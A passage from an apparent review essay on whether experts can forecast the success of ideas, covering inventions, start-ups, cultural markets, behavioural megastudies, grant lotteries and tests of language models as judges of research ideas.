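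| C: go forward, modest returns likely | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

If grades of A, B and C count as predictions of success, the analysts correctly identified 45 of the 60 successes and 396 of the 499 failures in the first period, a correlation of 0.38 between prediction and outcome. Among inventions that reached the market, the median return also fell with the grade, from 26% for A or B to −13% for C and −29% for D.

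The later results are much weaker, although the share of correct forecasts rose from 79% in the first period to 81% in the second. Åstebro and Koehler conclude that the analysts continued to forecast accurately. But the analysts had become harsher and gave 84% of ideas a D or an E. The figures by grade imply that they identified only 14 of the 40 later successes, and that the correlation fell to about 0.15. Rejecting every idea would have produced more correct forecasts, 89% in the first period and 91% in the second.

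The same problem affects the comparison with statistical models. Åstebro and Koehler built one model that imitated the analysts and another that predicted outcomes directly. The second used only four of the 37 points: profitability, development risk, how well the product worked, and legal protection. Both models did about as well as the analysts on the first set of ideas, but on the later set they were right only 72% and 66% of the time, less often than the analysts. The analysts gained this accuracy simply by rejecting more ideas. They now caught about a third of successes, while Åstebro and Koehler had set the models to catch about three quarters.

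Astebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, tried a simpler rule that counts an idea's good and bad ratings separately. They built the rule on data from one period, and it correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes in a later one. This tests counting rules better than Jetter and Albar's invented projects did, because the outcomes were real. But 86% is again lower than the score from rejecting every idea, so it is little help in judging whether the rule can find the successes.

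Åstebro and Koehler think the analysts' forecasts were too optimistic and too extreme because the analysts looked closely at each case and neglected the base rate. The analysts could look up similar past ideas, but until 1997 they had no figures on how many inventions succeed. The evidence is indirect, since the analysts gave grades, not probabilities. Åstebro and Koehler treated the chance that an idea would get a C or better as the analysts' estimate of its chance of success. But an analyst who gave a C, meaning that modest returns were likely, may not have thought success more likely than failure.

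Inventors knew their grades, so some may have given up because they got a D. In earlier work, Åstebro and a colleague estimated that this effect was small and that inventors' efforts mostly depended on how good their ideas were.

### Start-ups

The Venture Mentoring Service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoids the problem of self-fulfilling grades almost entirely. It gives free advice to people connected with MIT who want to start a business, and accepts nearly all of them. A staff member writes a short summary of each idea in a standard format and sends it to all the active mentors, who are experienced entrepreneurs and executives. The mentors say whether they would like to work on it. On average, about six of 144 mentors volunteer for each idea.

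*Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) measured how promising an idea looked by the number of mentors who volunteered. The founders never learned this number, and each venture started with two to four mentors however many had volunteered. Of the 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012, 22.4% later made regular sales. Ventures with one standard deviation more volunteers were 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so, after allowing for industry, stage and other facts visible in the summary. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, as low as the NIH figure, even though this sample includes ideas that hardly any mentor liked.

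The results differed sharply between industries. Mentors' interest predicted success in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, especially when the venture was based on academic research or had applied for a patent. It did not predict success in consumer products, websites and apps, or business software. A lack of data cannot be the main reason, because the second group had 384 ventures and the first only 221. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and reports the same difference.

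Scott and colleagues found that in technical fields, much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. Interest from mentors without doctorates predicted sales, while interest from those with doctorates did not. Fewer than a quarter of the mentors had a doctorate in science or medicine, which made that group's combined opinion noisier, so the result doesn't show that expertise is harmful. Scott and colleagues think the mentors predicted well together because there were many of them, with varied backgrounds.

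These results may understate how well the mentors could judge ideas. They were deciding how to spend their spare time, and some said they preferred ventures far from their own work, so a mentor might decline to work on an idea they expected to make money.

Professional investors have stronger incentives to forecast success, but usually only the companies they chose leave a record. In a 2014 paper, William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf examined the scores that a successful venture capital firm had given companies when it first invested. The scores were unrelated to how the investments turned out, according to *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025). Range restriction makes this result much less informative, because the firm had already turned down most of the companies it considered. The 2014 paper also reports that 55% of American start-ups with venture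 capital closed at a loss, while the best 6% produced half of the total gross return. With outcomes this skewed, a few lucky or unlucky cases can hide any relationship between scores and returns in one firm's portfolio.

Jang and Kaplan avoided much of this problem by also tracking the rejected companies. They obtained the records of a Chicago firm that considered more than 8,000 young companies between 2015 and 2021, analysed and scored 366 of them, and invested in 114. They looked up how much venture capital each had raised by March 2024. The figures below are for companies in the Midwest, the firm's target region.

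| Outcome | Refused without scoring | Scored, then refused | Backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Failed or stopped raising money | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The firm did well at both stages, but in different ways. The quick first cut mainly removed future failures. The failure rate was 56% among companies the firm refused at once and 32% among those it refused after scoring. The closer analysis lowered the failure rate only from 32% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance, but it more than doubled the share of companies that raised $10 million or more.

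The firm's missed winners can also be counted from its records, unlike those of the publishers who refused Harry Potter. The percentages imply that the firm backed about 36 companies that went on to raise at least $10 million and refused about 390. It could not have backed them all with funds of $10 million to $30 million, and it refused many because they were in the wrong industry or at too early a stage. Although the firm missed most of the winners, it had considerable skill, since the companies it backed were more than four times as likely to raise at least $10 million as those it refused without scoring.

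Money raised is a doubtful measure of success, because it reflects the opinions of other investors, who may share the firm's tastes. Jang and Kaplan checked it against the firm's own returns. By the end of 2022, the typical investment in a company that had raised at least $10 million had tripled in value, while the typical investment in the others was worth what the firm had paid. One company, however, raised less than $1 million and sold for almost 70 times the firm's investment. The firm's support may also have helped its companies, but the initial investments averaged only $110,000 and the firm gave little practical advice.

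The firm had scored each company's team, market, product and prospects of a later sale or further funding. A strong team predicted raising the first $1 million but not larger amounts, while a strong product predicted raising $10 million and $25 million. Jang and Kaplan conclude that investors give too much weight to founders. Their evidence that this firm did so is mixed, because its choices depended significantly on the product and the prospects of a sale, not on the team, once they allowed for industry and timing. Companies with high scores for both product and market did better than those the firm backed, but Jang and Kaplan tried several combinations on the same data, so this one may work less well on new companies.

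Judges did worse in a national business-plan competition in Nigeria. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, found that the judges' scores had no correlation with a business's survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. Winners received grants, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers analysed winners and losers separately and found no useful relationship in either group.

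They then gave machine-learning programs many facts about the entrants and compared the programs' predictions with those of simple models of the kind economists use. The programs did not predict noticeably better, and no method predicted well. A World Bank post on the study reports that men in their thirties with high scores on a Raven test, a set of abstract puzzles, were more likely to succeed. The puzzle test alone often predicted success as well as the elaborate models. These results do not cover language models that read the ideas themselves.

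The Nigerian judges scored only entrants who had submitted a business plan, so range restriction may have lowered the correlation. But the organisers had to choose from this group, so a higher correlation among all entrants wouldn't have helped them. In a business-plan competition in Ghana, Fafchamps and Woodruff found a positive correlation between scores and later growth. Scott and colleagues point out that the entrants in Ghana knew their scores, which could have influenced what they did next.

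### Products and performances

Kornish and Ulrich, in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, tested whether the quality of an original idea predicts sales even after designers have developed it into a product. They studied household products from Quirky, a company that developed ideas sent in by the public, and had consumers and experts rate the original ideas. Ideas rated one standard deviation higher sold about 50% more. The consumers predicted sales better than the experts did, and 20 of them were enough for a reliable rating.

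Design therefore did not eliminate the differences between the original ideas, at least among those Quirky chose to make. Nobody knows how the rejected ideas would have sold. The American Marketing Association's *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (2017) advises companies to focus on the customer's need throughout development to preserve the original idea's value.

Film scripts show a similar pattern. Scott and colleagues cite two studies in which the price of a script predicted how well the finished film did commercially. As with publishers' advances, buyers may have caused part of this correlation themselves.

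In *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, Kornish and Jones (2021) found that people rate raw ideas higher when the descriptions use more words. A company that asks the public for suggestions may therefore end up choosing the contributors who write the most. MIT's mentoring service largely prevents this bias, because one staff member wrote nearly all its summaries.

The accuracy of a forecast may also depend on whether the judge creates work or manages people who do. For a 2016 paper, the management scholar Justin Berg asked 339 circus professionals to forecast how audiences would respond to new acts, and compared their forecasts with the responses of 13,248 audience members. Creators forecast the success of other people's acts better than managers did, but they overrated their own acts and lost their advantage there.

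Berg's explanation is that managers are too quick to dismiss unusual ideas because they mostly judge ideas, while creators also regularly come up with them. A laboratory experiment gave this some support. He also found that creators whose weak ideas had succeeded in the past forecast less accurately, presumably because they had learned the wrong lesson from lucky successes. A circus could use these results by asking performers to judge one another's proposals but not their own.

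### Why rejecting is easier than ranking

| Study | Judges and ideas | Outcome | Result | Ideas missing from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Agha | NIH committees; 137,215 grants | Citations | 15% fewer for a score one standard deviation worse | Unfunded proposals |
| Fang and colleagues | NIH committees; 102,740 grants | Citations | r about 0.09 | All with scores worse than 20 |
| Åstebro and Koehler | Canadian analysts; 559 inventions, then 465 | Reached the market | r = 0.38, then about 0.15 | None refused, but inventors knew their grades |
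| Scott and colleagues | MIT mentors; 652 ventures | Regular sales | r about 0.09; no link in software or consumer goods | Few |
| Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf | One investment firm; its own companies | Investment results | No link | All refused companies |
| Jang and Kaplan | One investment firm; over 8,000 companies | Raised $10 million | 7% if refused unscored, 15% if scored and refused, 32% if backed | Few |
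| McKenzie and Sansone | Competition judges; Nigerian businesses | Survival, jobs, sales, profits | No correlation | Entrants who submitted no plan |
| Kornish and Ulrich | Consumers and experts; household products | Sales | About 50% higher for a rating one standard deviation better | Products never made |
| Berg | Circus creators and managers; new acts | Audience response | Creators better, except on their own acts | Acts never developed |

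In most of these records, experts reject bad ideas more reliably than they rank the remaining ones. One reason is that a single serious flaw can make an idea fail, while success needs everything to go right. Suppose an idea must clear five hurdles, each with a 60% chance, and an expert can foresee the outcome of only two. The expert correctly rejects every idea that will fail either one. But an approved idea must still clear the other three, so only 22% of approved ideas succeed. The expert also can't rank the approved ideas, because they all look equally good.

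The Canadian analysts worked in roughly this way. If they found a critical flaw in an idea, they graded it D or E, however good it was otherwise. In the first period, 96% of the ideas they graded D or E failed, while only 30% of those they graded A, B or C succeeded.

These percentages exaggerate the difference, though, because 89% of all the ideas failed. An idea graded D or E was about a third as likely as the average idea to reach the market, and one graded A to C was almost three times as likely. Relative to the base rate, the analysts were about equally good at spotting successes and failures, and their approvals were wrong more often mainly because few ideas succeed.

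Experts can also sometimes pick out the very best ideas, though not dependably. NIH scores of 2 or better predicted more citations, and 71% of the first group of inventions graded A reached the market. Neither of the two inventions graded A in the later period did. Experts have more difficulty ranking ideas in the middle. Inventions graded B did only slightly better than those graded C, and projects with NIH scores from 3 to 20 were hard to tell apart. A committee choosing between its tenth and eleventh favourites is usually working in this middle range.

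Adding judges helps here, because their individual errors partly cancel out. If one judge's ratings have a correlation of *r* with the outcome, and any two judges' ratings have a correlation of *c* with each other, the average of *k* judges has a validity of

*r* × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

With *r* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.20, five judges together reach 0.17 and twenty reach 0.20, but no number of judges can exceed 0.22 because judges share some of their errors. A varied group, such as the MIT mentors, has a lower *c* and therefore a higher limit. This is one way a crowd of non-specialists can do better than a few specialists who all trained in the same place.

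Experts probably predict success better in fields where more of what decides it is visible when they judge the idea. A summary of a medical device can state what disease it treats, how it works and whether a patent protects it. But a phone app's success may depend on whether early users happen to tell their friends, which a summary can't show. This fits Simonton's expectation that forecasts should be better where people agree on what counts as good work.

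The Chicago investors are an apparent exception. They chose fairly well among software, consumer and financial technology companies, where the MIT mentors' interest predicted nothing. But the investors had more than a short summary to go on, and rated the founders' skills, customers' response to the product and the strength of existing investors. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* concludes that fields differ in the information a judge needs, which fits both cases. For a new app, a few weeks of data on how many customers return may be more useful than the opinions of another hundred mentors.

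## Experiments that test whether outcomes could have been foreseen

The MIT mentors' interest did not predict which apps would make sales. A better judge might have seen something they missed, or the sales might have depended on accidents that nobody could foresee. Follow-up studies cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each product comes out only once.

Experiments can separate chance from poor forecasting by running the same contest several times. Suppose a hundred films open in two similar towns that get no news of each other. The films are the same, but the accidents differ, such as who happens to see each film first. If ticket sales in the two towns have a correlation of *R*, the best possible forecast made before the opening has a validity (its correlation with actual sales) of √*R*. If *R* is 0.25, the maximum validity is 0.5, and a critic who reaches 0.45 is close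 to the best possible. If *R* is 0.9, the maximum is 0.95, and the same critic is missing much that could have been foreseen.

Knowing the limit of predictability also helps people decide whether to pay for better forecasts. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that even an inaccurate method has little room for improvement if it is already close to that limit.

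### The Music Lab

*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes an ideal test of whether *Harry Potter* was bound to succeed. The test would rewind the world to the day the book came out and rerun history several times. If it became a hit every time, its success came from the book itself, but if it became a hit only once, chance played a part.

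For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, many of them American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download any they liked. To find songs that nobody knew, they took a random sample of about 200 bands from a music site, removed those that toured widely or had many visitors to their pages, and invited the rest. Fifty-one bands agreed to take part. The researchers report that a student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of them.

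The website assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. One group of about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, or "worlds", had about 700 people each and also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, and visitors did not know that other worlds existed.

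People in the group without download counts cannot follow each other's choices, so a song's share of the downloads in this group measures its *appeal*. Appeal may differ from artistic quality, but a record company would want to know it before a release.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. They measured inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them.

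| | Random grid | List in order of popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient without download counts | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Showing the counts therefore made the hits bigger and made it harder to predict which songs would become hits. Salganik and colleagues measured *unpredictability* by taking the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, then averaging it over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. If a song had 2% of the downloads in one world and 6% in another, the difference was four percentage points. For comparison, they split the group without counts into random halves 1,000 times and measured the difference between the halves, which comes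 only from having different people in each.

In both versions, unpredictability was higher across the worlds than between the halves. It was about 50% higher with the list than with the grid, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A forecaster could not have removed the extra unpredictability in the worlds by learning more about the songs or the listeners, because both were effectively the same in every world.

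### What the songs' appeal still decided

The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a 2007 article for *The New York Times*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. He also wrote that a song among the top five in appeal had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. Those odds are poor for a record company, but a song picked at random would have had a chance of only about 10%.

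Salganik and Watts calculated how much an executive would gain from testing the songs on an audience before release. Someone who knew nothing about the songs would predict that each gets 1/48 of the downloads. An executive who knew every song's appeal would reduce the total error of those predictions by only 16% in the version with the list.

Salganik and Watts also ran a third experiment with 2,930 older and more international visitors, who listened to about twice as many songs each. Knowing the songs' appeal to this audience reduced the error by 38%. They suspect that people who try more songs are less likely to overlook the good ones. But using actual sales in one of these markets to predict sales in the other would have been no better than guessing. The error fell by 2% in one direction and rose by 3% in the other. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half of most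 of the teenagers' worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of older listeners.

Appeal seems to predict the order of the songs much better than their exact shares. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the data from the first two experiments, splitting the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half. He found that the songs' popularity moved closer to their appeal in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rank correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.78 in the second with the grid, and from 0.57 to 0.66 with the list. For the second half, random samples of the same size from the group without counts reached 0.79 for the grid and 0.75 for the list, so with the grid, following the crowd had almost stopped distorting the order by the end.

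He explains when an accidental early lead disappears. Suppose only 15% of people would choose song A over song B if left alone, but by accident 95% of the first listeners choose A. If later listeners give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, about 55% choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. The next group then sees a smaller majority for A, so even fewer choose it, and B eventually takes the lead. A can stay ahead only if the crowd's influence is so strong that new listeners choose it at least as often as earlier ones did. His experiment tested seven choices between pairs of pictures, songs and texts. The option that people preferred when left alone won every trial, even though he had given the other option a head start.

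In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts secretly reversed songs' popularity counts partway through the experiment, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the best songs were recovering by the end, and van de Rijt found that in both worlds with reversed counts, the originally most popular song was already getting more downloads than the song that had replaced it.

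These corrections need time and continued access. The website displayed every song until the end, while a bookshop sends unsold copies back to the publisher after a few months. Salganik and colleagues also expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention. Early bad luck can therefore still ruin a good book's sales. But an executive who tested the Music Lab songs first could have predicted their order fairly well, though not how big the hits would be, so the experiment does not support the common conclusion that success is nearly all luck.

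The way a market displays its products also affects how predictable it is. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, reports an experiment with science stories which found that social influence does not inherently make markets unpredictable. Good stories succeed more easily when a site puts the stories with the best estimated quality at the top, instead of the most popular ones.

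### When popularity changes what people make

The songs in the Music Lab were finished before anyone voted on them, but most creators can see what is selling while they work. In Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues' *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), 1,008 people took turns choosing one of up to 12 small black-and-white images and changing up to 24 of its 256 pixels, aiming to make one that later participants would choose. In half of the 128 separate markets, participants could see how often others had chosen each image.

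Participants who saw popularity counts built on popular images more often, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.61 to 0.69. They also made smaller changes and were less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different. For most of the experiment, other people rated their results as less attractive and less creative. The gap shrank and may have reversed towards the end, perhaps because cautious changes do less damage to an image that is already good. Displaying popularity can therefore make it easier to predict what the next product will look like, because it resembles the last one, but harder to predict which product will succeed.

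Judges who see each other's votes have the same problem, and AI models may have it more severely than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab with 13 language models, using the lyrics of 48 new songs. When the models could see earlier recommendations, their choices moved away from their independent ones about nine times as far as people's had with the grid, and four times as far with the list. For all 13 models, the first 30 recommenders' choices under the list predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did. The comparison with people is rough, because the models read lyrics instead of listening and had to pick exactly four songs. More capable models followed the crowd less, so the newest ones may do better. A company that asks many models or employees to rate ideas can avoid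 the problem by collecting all the ratings before showing any.

### The ceiling on social media

Nobody can rerun a real market, but a very large dataset can show how well outcomes can be predicted in practice. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often people would repost links on Twitter. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to 100 popular websites, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last week.

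| Information given to the model | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| The content, including how the same link had done before | well under 5% |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | close to 20% |
| The same, plus the user's past success | 42% |
| The same, for tweets with complete data | 48% |

The best result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69, far above anything in the records of grants or start-ups. But the model relies almost entirely on who posted the link. One user had 76 million followers and many had about 100, so it was easy to predict which of them would get more reposts. Adding facts about the content to a user's past success hardly improved the predictions. The model would therefore be little help to a newspaper deciding which of two stories to post from its own account.

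Martin and colleagues wanted to know whether the other half of the variation was luck or something their data did not cover. They built a simulated network of seven million people in which each message had a known appeal, meaning the average number of people each person passes it on to. They ran the same message from the same starting user 1,000 times, so any differences between those runs could only be luck. They repeated this for many users and levels of appeal, eight billion runs in all.

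If all messages had the same appeal, a forecaster who knew the starting user could explain about 93% of the variation in how far messages spread. If appeal varied by just 15% between messages, the limit fell to 60%, even for a forecaster who knew each message's appeal exactly. The most appealing messages sometimes spread enormously and sometimes die at once, so differences in appeal add more luck than information, even though they should make better messages easier to pick out. In one set of simulations, raising the typical error in judging appeal from 20% to 30% of a message's appeal lowered the share explained from 80% to less than 60%.

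Martin and colleagues conclude that their predictions on Twitter came close to the realistic limit. Their simulation supports a limit well below 100%, but the exact figure depends on a much simplified account of how messages spread. Their measure is also sensitive to a few enormous successes, and a forecaster might do better at a different task, such as naming the hundred most popular links.

They also exclude forecasts of a message's final size made after it has started to spread, a method that makes many published forecasts look better. Early success predicts later success well, as a film's opening weekend predicts its total sales. A studio can use this to decide how much more to spend on advertising, but not to choose which film to make.

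### Forecasting the results of trials

Researchers can also test forecasters directly by asking them to predict a trial's results before anyone has seen the results. The trial measures every option, including those the forecasters would have rejected, so there is no range restriction.

In the largest test of this kind, Katy Milkman, Angela Duckworth and colleagues tried 54 four-week programmes for getting gym members to exercise more (*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, 2021). Thirty scientists from 15 American universities took part, and 61,293 members were divided among the programmes, with at least 455 in each group and over 1,000 on average, according to Shaywitz's *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap* (2022).

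About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one gave people a small extra reward for coming back after missing a planned workout. Only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Impartial judges tried to forecast the results but failed to identify the most effective programmes.

In a 2018 paper, *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested whether experts could forecast the results of an experiment. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and tried 18 ways of motivating them, including different rates of pay, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers. They told 208 academic experts how three of these had worked and asked them to forecast the results of the other 15. The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with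 the actual results.

The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts of 96% of them. Professors with more citations or a higher rank did no better than others. People without expertise put the 15 methods in order about as well as the experts did, though their numerical forecasts were worse.

Pooling cannot explain the whole contrast with the gym study, because it only combines information the judges already have. Three other differences probably matter more. First, the key-pressing methods varied widely in effect, from about 1,600 to 2,200 key presses on average, and it was easy to guess that decent pay would work better than a thank-you note. Many of the gym programmes were variations on reminders and small rewards, so forecasters had to separate options that were nearly alike, as reviewers do when they rank the middle group of grant proposals.

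Second, DellaVigna and Pope's experts knew how hard people had actually worked for no pay, low pay and higher pay, and could place the other methods on that scale. The gym forecasters had to imagine how a small change would affect a habit over four weeks.

Third, a trial measures its results with some error, which lowers the correlation of even a perfect forecast. If a fraction *f* of the variation in measured results reflects real differences, a forecaster who knows every true effect will reach a correlation of only √*f*. The error was small in the key-pressing trial, where a typical average was accurate to about 30 presses in a range of 600. The gym programmes differed less, so error probably made up more of the variation between them. If it made up half, a perfect forecast would reach a correlation of 0.71. Error of this kind can make good forecasts look mediocre, but it cannot explain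 why forecasts failed altogether.

Where forecasts fail, Milkman and colleagues recommend testing many options at once in a megastudy. But somebody still has to predict whether the winner will work elsewhere. Researchers run megastudies because results from different settings are hard to compare. But as Collins points out in *Megastudy scepticism*, the more the setting matters, the less we can learn about other places from a result in one chain of gyms. He would rather see a few programmes tested in several settings.

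### How often favoured changes work

Software companies routinely run *A/B tests*, in which they show the current version of a page to one random group of users and a changed version to another, then compare a measure such as sales per visitor. Teams build only the changes they expect to work, so the share that succeeds shows how often their forecasts were right.

Ron Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft, and Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School published the best-known figures on how often tested changes succeed in a 2017 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Across Microsoft, about a third of tested changes improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no difference and a third made it worse. At Google and at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, only 10% to 20% succeeded. In a 2022 paper, Kohavi and two colleagues reported a success rate of 8% for search at the rental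 company Airbnb.

The same article also describes an idea that managers underestimated. A Bing employee suggested a small change to how the site displayed ad headlines. Managers gave it a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it on his own initiative. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

A success rate of 10% doesn't show that the teams have no skill, because the ideas they reject are never tested and may be worse. The rate also tends to be lower for products that companies have been improving for years, because the easy improvements have already been made. Many changes that seem to make no difference may have small benefits that the test could not detect.

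Some apparent successes are also false. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 changes really help and the tests detect 80% of those, or 64. Under the usual statistical standard, about 2.5% of the other 920, or 23, will also appear to help. More than a quarter of the 87 apparent successes are therefore false.

These figures show that professional teams with excellent data are wrong about most of the changes they favour, even when the result arrives within weeks. This hardly matters to them because testing is so cheap, but funders of laboratory research cannot test ideas so cheaply.

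### Partial lotteries for research grants

Some research funders have responded to weak forecasts by leaving part of the decision to chance. In a *partial lottery*, a funder usually works in three steps:

1. Reviewers remove proposals that are ineligible or clearly too weak.
2. In some schemes, they also pick out a few outstanding proposals, which get money at once.
3. The funder draws at random from the remaining proposals until the money runs out.

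The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a lottery in 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each, for unusual ideas. Reviewers check only whether a proposal is exploratory, workable and potentially transformative, and all that pass enter the draw. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation combined jury selection with a draw in a scheme for daring projects from 2017. The Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots since 2021, but only for proposals near the cut-off that its reviewers cannot tell apart. The British Academy began choosing the winners of its small grants, worth up to £10,000, by lottery in 2022.

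The case for a lottery is strongest near the funding cut-off, where NIH application scores barely predicted later citations. Reviewers also disagree. In a discussion of the essay *Randomness in Science*, which favours lotteries, its author cited an analysis of 4,000 British social science proposals in which the scores of two reviewers of the same proposal had a correlation of only 0.2. With four reviewers per proposal, the average scores of two separate panels would then correlate at 0.5. If each panel funded its top 20%, the two would agree on only about 43% of their choices, assuming scores follow bell curves. Much of the result already depends on who reviews a proposal, and a lottery makes this chance open and gives each proposal in it the same odds.

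Lotteries save less work and reduce bias less than their supporters expect. Most of the work goes into writing proposals, not ranking them. When Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants for the New Zealand grants in 2020, most said that the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application. A draw treats everyone in it equally, but reviewers still decide who enters. If they pass 40% of the proposals from famous universities and 30% of equally good ones from elsewhere, the winners will show the same imbalance. The British Academy has reported a more diverse group of winners since it introduced the draw, but it had no comparison group, and a change in who applied could have had the same effect.

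Applicants' support for lotteries depends on the kind of grant. In the New Zealand survey, 63% of the 126 respondents supported a lottery for the Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% supported one for other kinds of grant, and 37% opposed it. Support was higher among people who had won funding. Only about four in ten of those invited responded to the survey.

The main argument against lotteries is that even a weak ranking is better than none. The NIH records suggest this is true, but it does not hold if reviewers cannot see promise in unfamiliar work, as in Avin's simulation. A lottery can also encourage poor proposals. A commenter on *Randomness in Science* warned that researchers would submit as many hasty applications as possible, since each one gives them another chance of winning. The author replied that a funder could allow one application per person and remove obvious nonsense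 before the draw.

The commenter suggested drawing a random subset of the proposals and examining only those, very thoroughly. Suppose a funder can either skim 100 proposals with a validity of 0.1 or study a random 20 of them with a validity of 0.3. According to the selection formula, backing the top-scored proposal gains 0.25 standard deviations in the first case and 0.56 in the second. The thorough review would be better as long as its validity was above about 0.13. It is unclear, though, whether more careful reading improves reviewers' forecasts that much.

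Trials could settle some of this, but no published trial seems yet to have compared the later output of projects chosen by lottery with that of projects chosen by reviewers in the usual way. The surveys measure whether people accept a lottery, and the diversity figures measure who wins, but neither shows whether the research is better or worse.

The existing schemes are probably too small to answer the question. If the projects chosen by reviewers were better by a fifth of a standard deviation, which among NIH grants would be about 120 citations, a trial would need about 390 of them and 390 projects drawn by lot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The citations would then take several years to accumulate. Comparing the winners of a draw with its losers would be easier, but it would measure the benefit of receiving a grant, not the skill of the reviewers.

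A funder could learn more by having reviewers score every eligible proposal, sealing the scores, and then drawing the winners by lot from the whole range. The correlation between scores and results would be free of range restriction, and high scores could not improve results by attracting money. The experiment would directly measure how well reviewers can forecast research, which forty years of NIH records could not do.

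## Tests of AI models as judges of research ideas

A language model can read thousands of proposals in a day, so a funder with an accurate model could score every proposal and would have less reason to hold a lottery. It can also read the idea itself, whereas the machine-learning programs that did poorly on Nigerian business plans used facts about the entrants. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether language models have *research taste*, the skill of judging which research questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

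Some of these tests check a model's judgments against experimental results, some against later citations, and some against the preferences of experienced researchers. Only experimental results show whether an idea worked. Citations show how much attention a finished paper attracted, and a model that matched researchers' preferences perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

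Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared how well language models and experts could predict which of two AI research ideas had worked better. The ideas in each pair shared a goal, such as tricking a chatbot into giving forbidden answers, and came from a single paper at a leading AI conference that had tested both under the same conditions. A language model wrote a description of each idea that left out its results. The right answer was the idea that had done better on most of the benchmarks.

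Their system combined GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with a search tool for earlier papers. They trained it further on 6,000 older pairs, labeled only with which idea had won.

| Judge | Pairs | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search, no further training | 1,585 published | 52% | 49–54% |
| Trained system | 1,585 published | 77% | 75–79% |
| Majority of five experts | 45 published | 49% | 35–63% |
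| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 published | 60% | 45–73% |
| Trained system | 45 published | 64% | 50–77% |
| Trained system | 33 unpublished | 64% | 47–78% |

The intervals treat every pair as independent, so they are too narrow wherever several pairs come from one paper.

The untrained model may have some skill, even though its 52% score looks like guessing. Wen and colleagues asked it about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the choice changed. A model that changed its choice on a fifth of the pairs and was right on 65% of the rest would score 52%.

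Further training gave the model plenty of practice with clear feedback, which Kahneman and Klein say a good hunch needs. Few people could get as much practice from their own work. In a related project, researchers took an average of 103 hours to carry out one idea. At that rate, 6,000 ideas would take one person about 300 working years. People also learn by reading about others' results, but more slowly than a model does.

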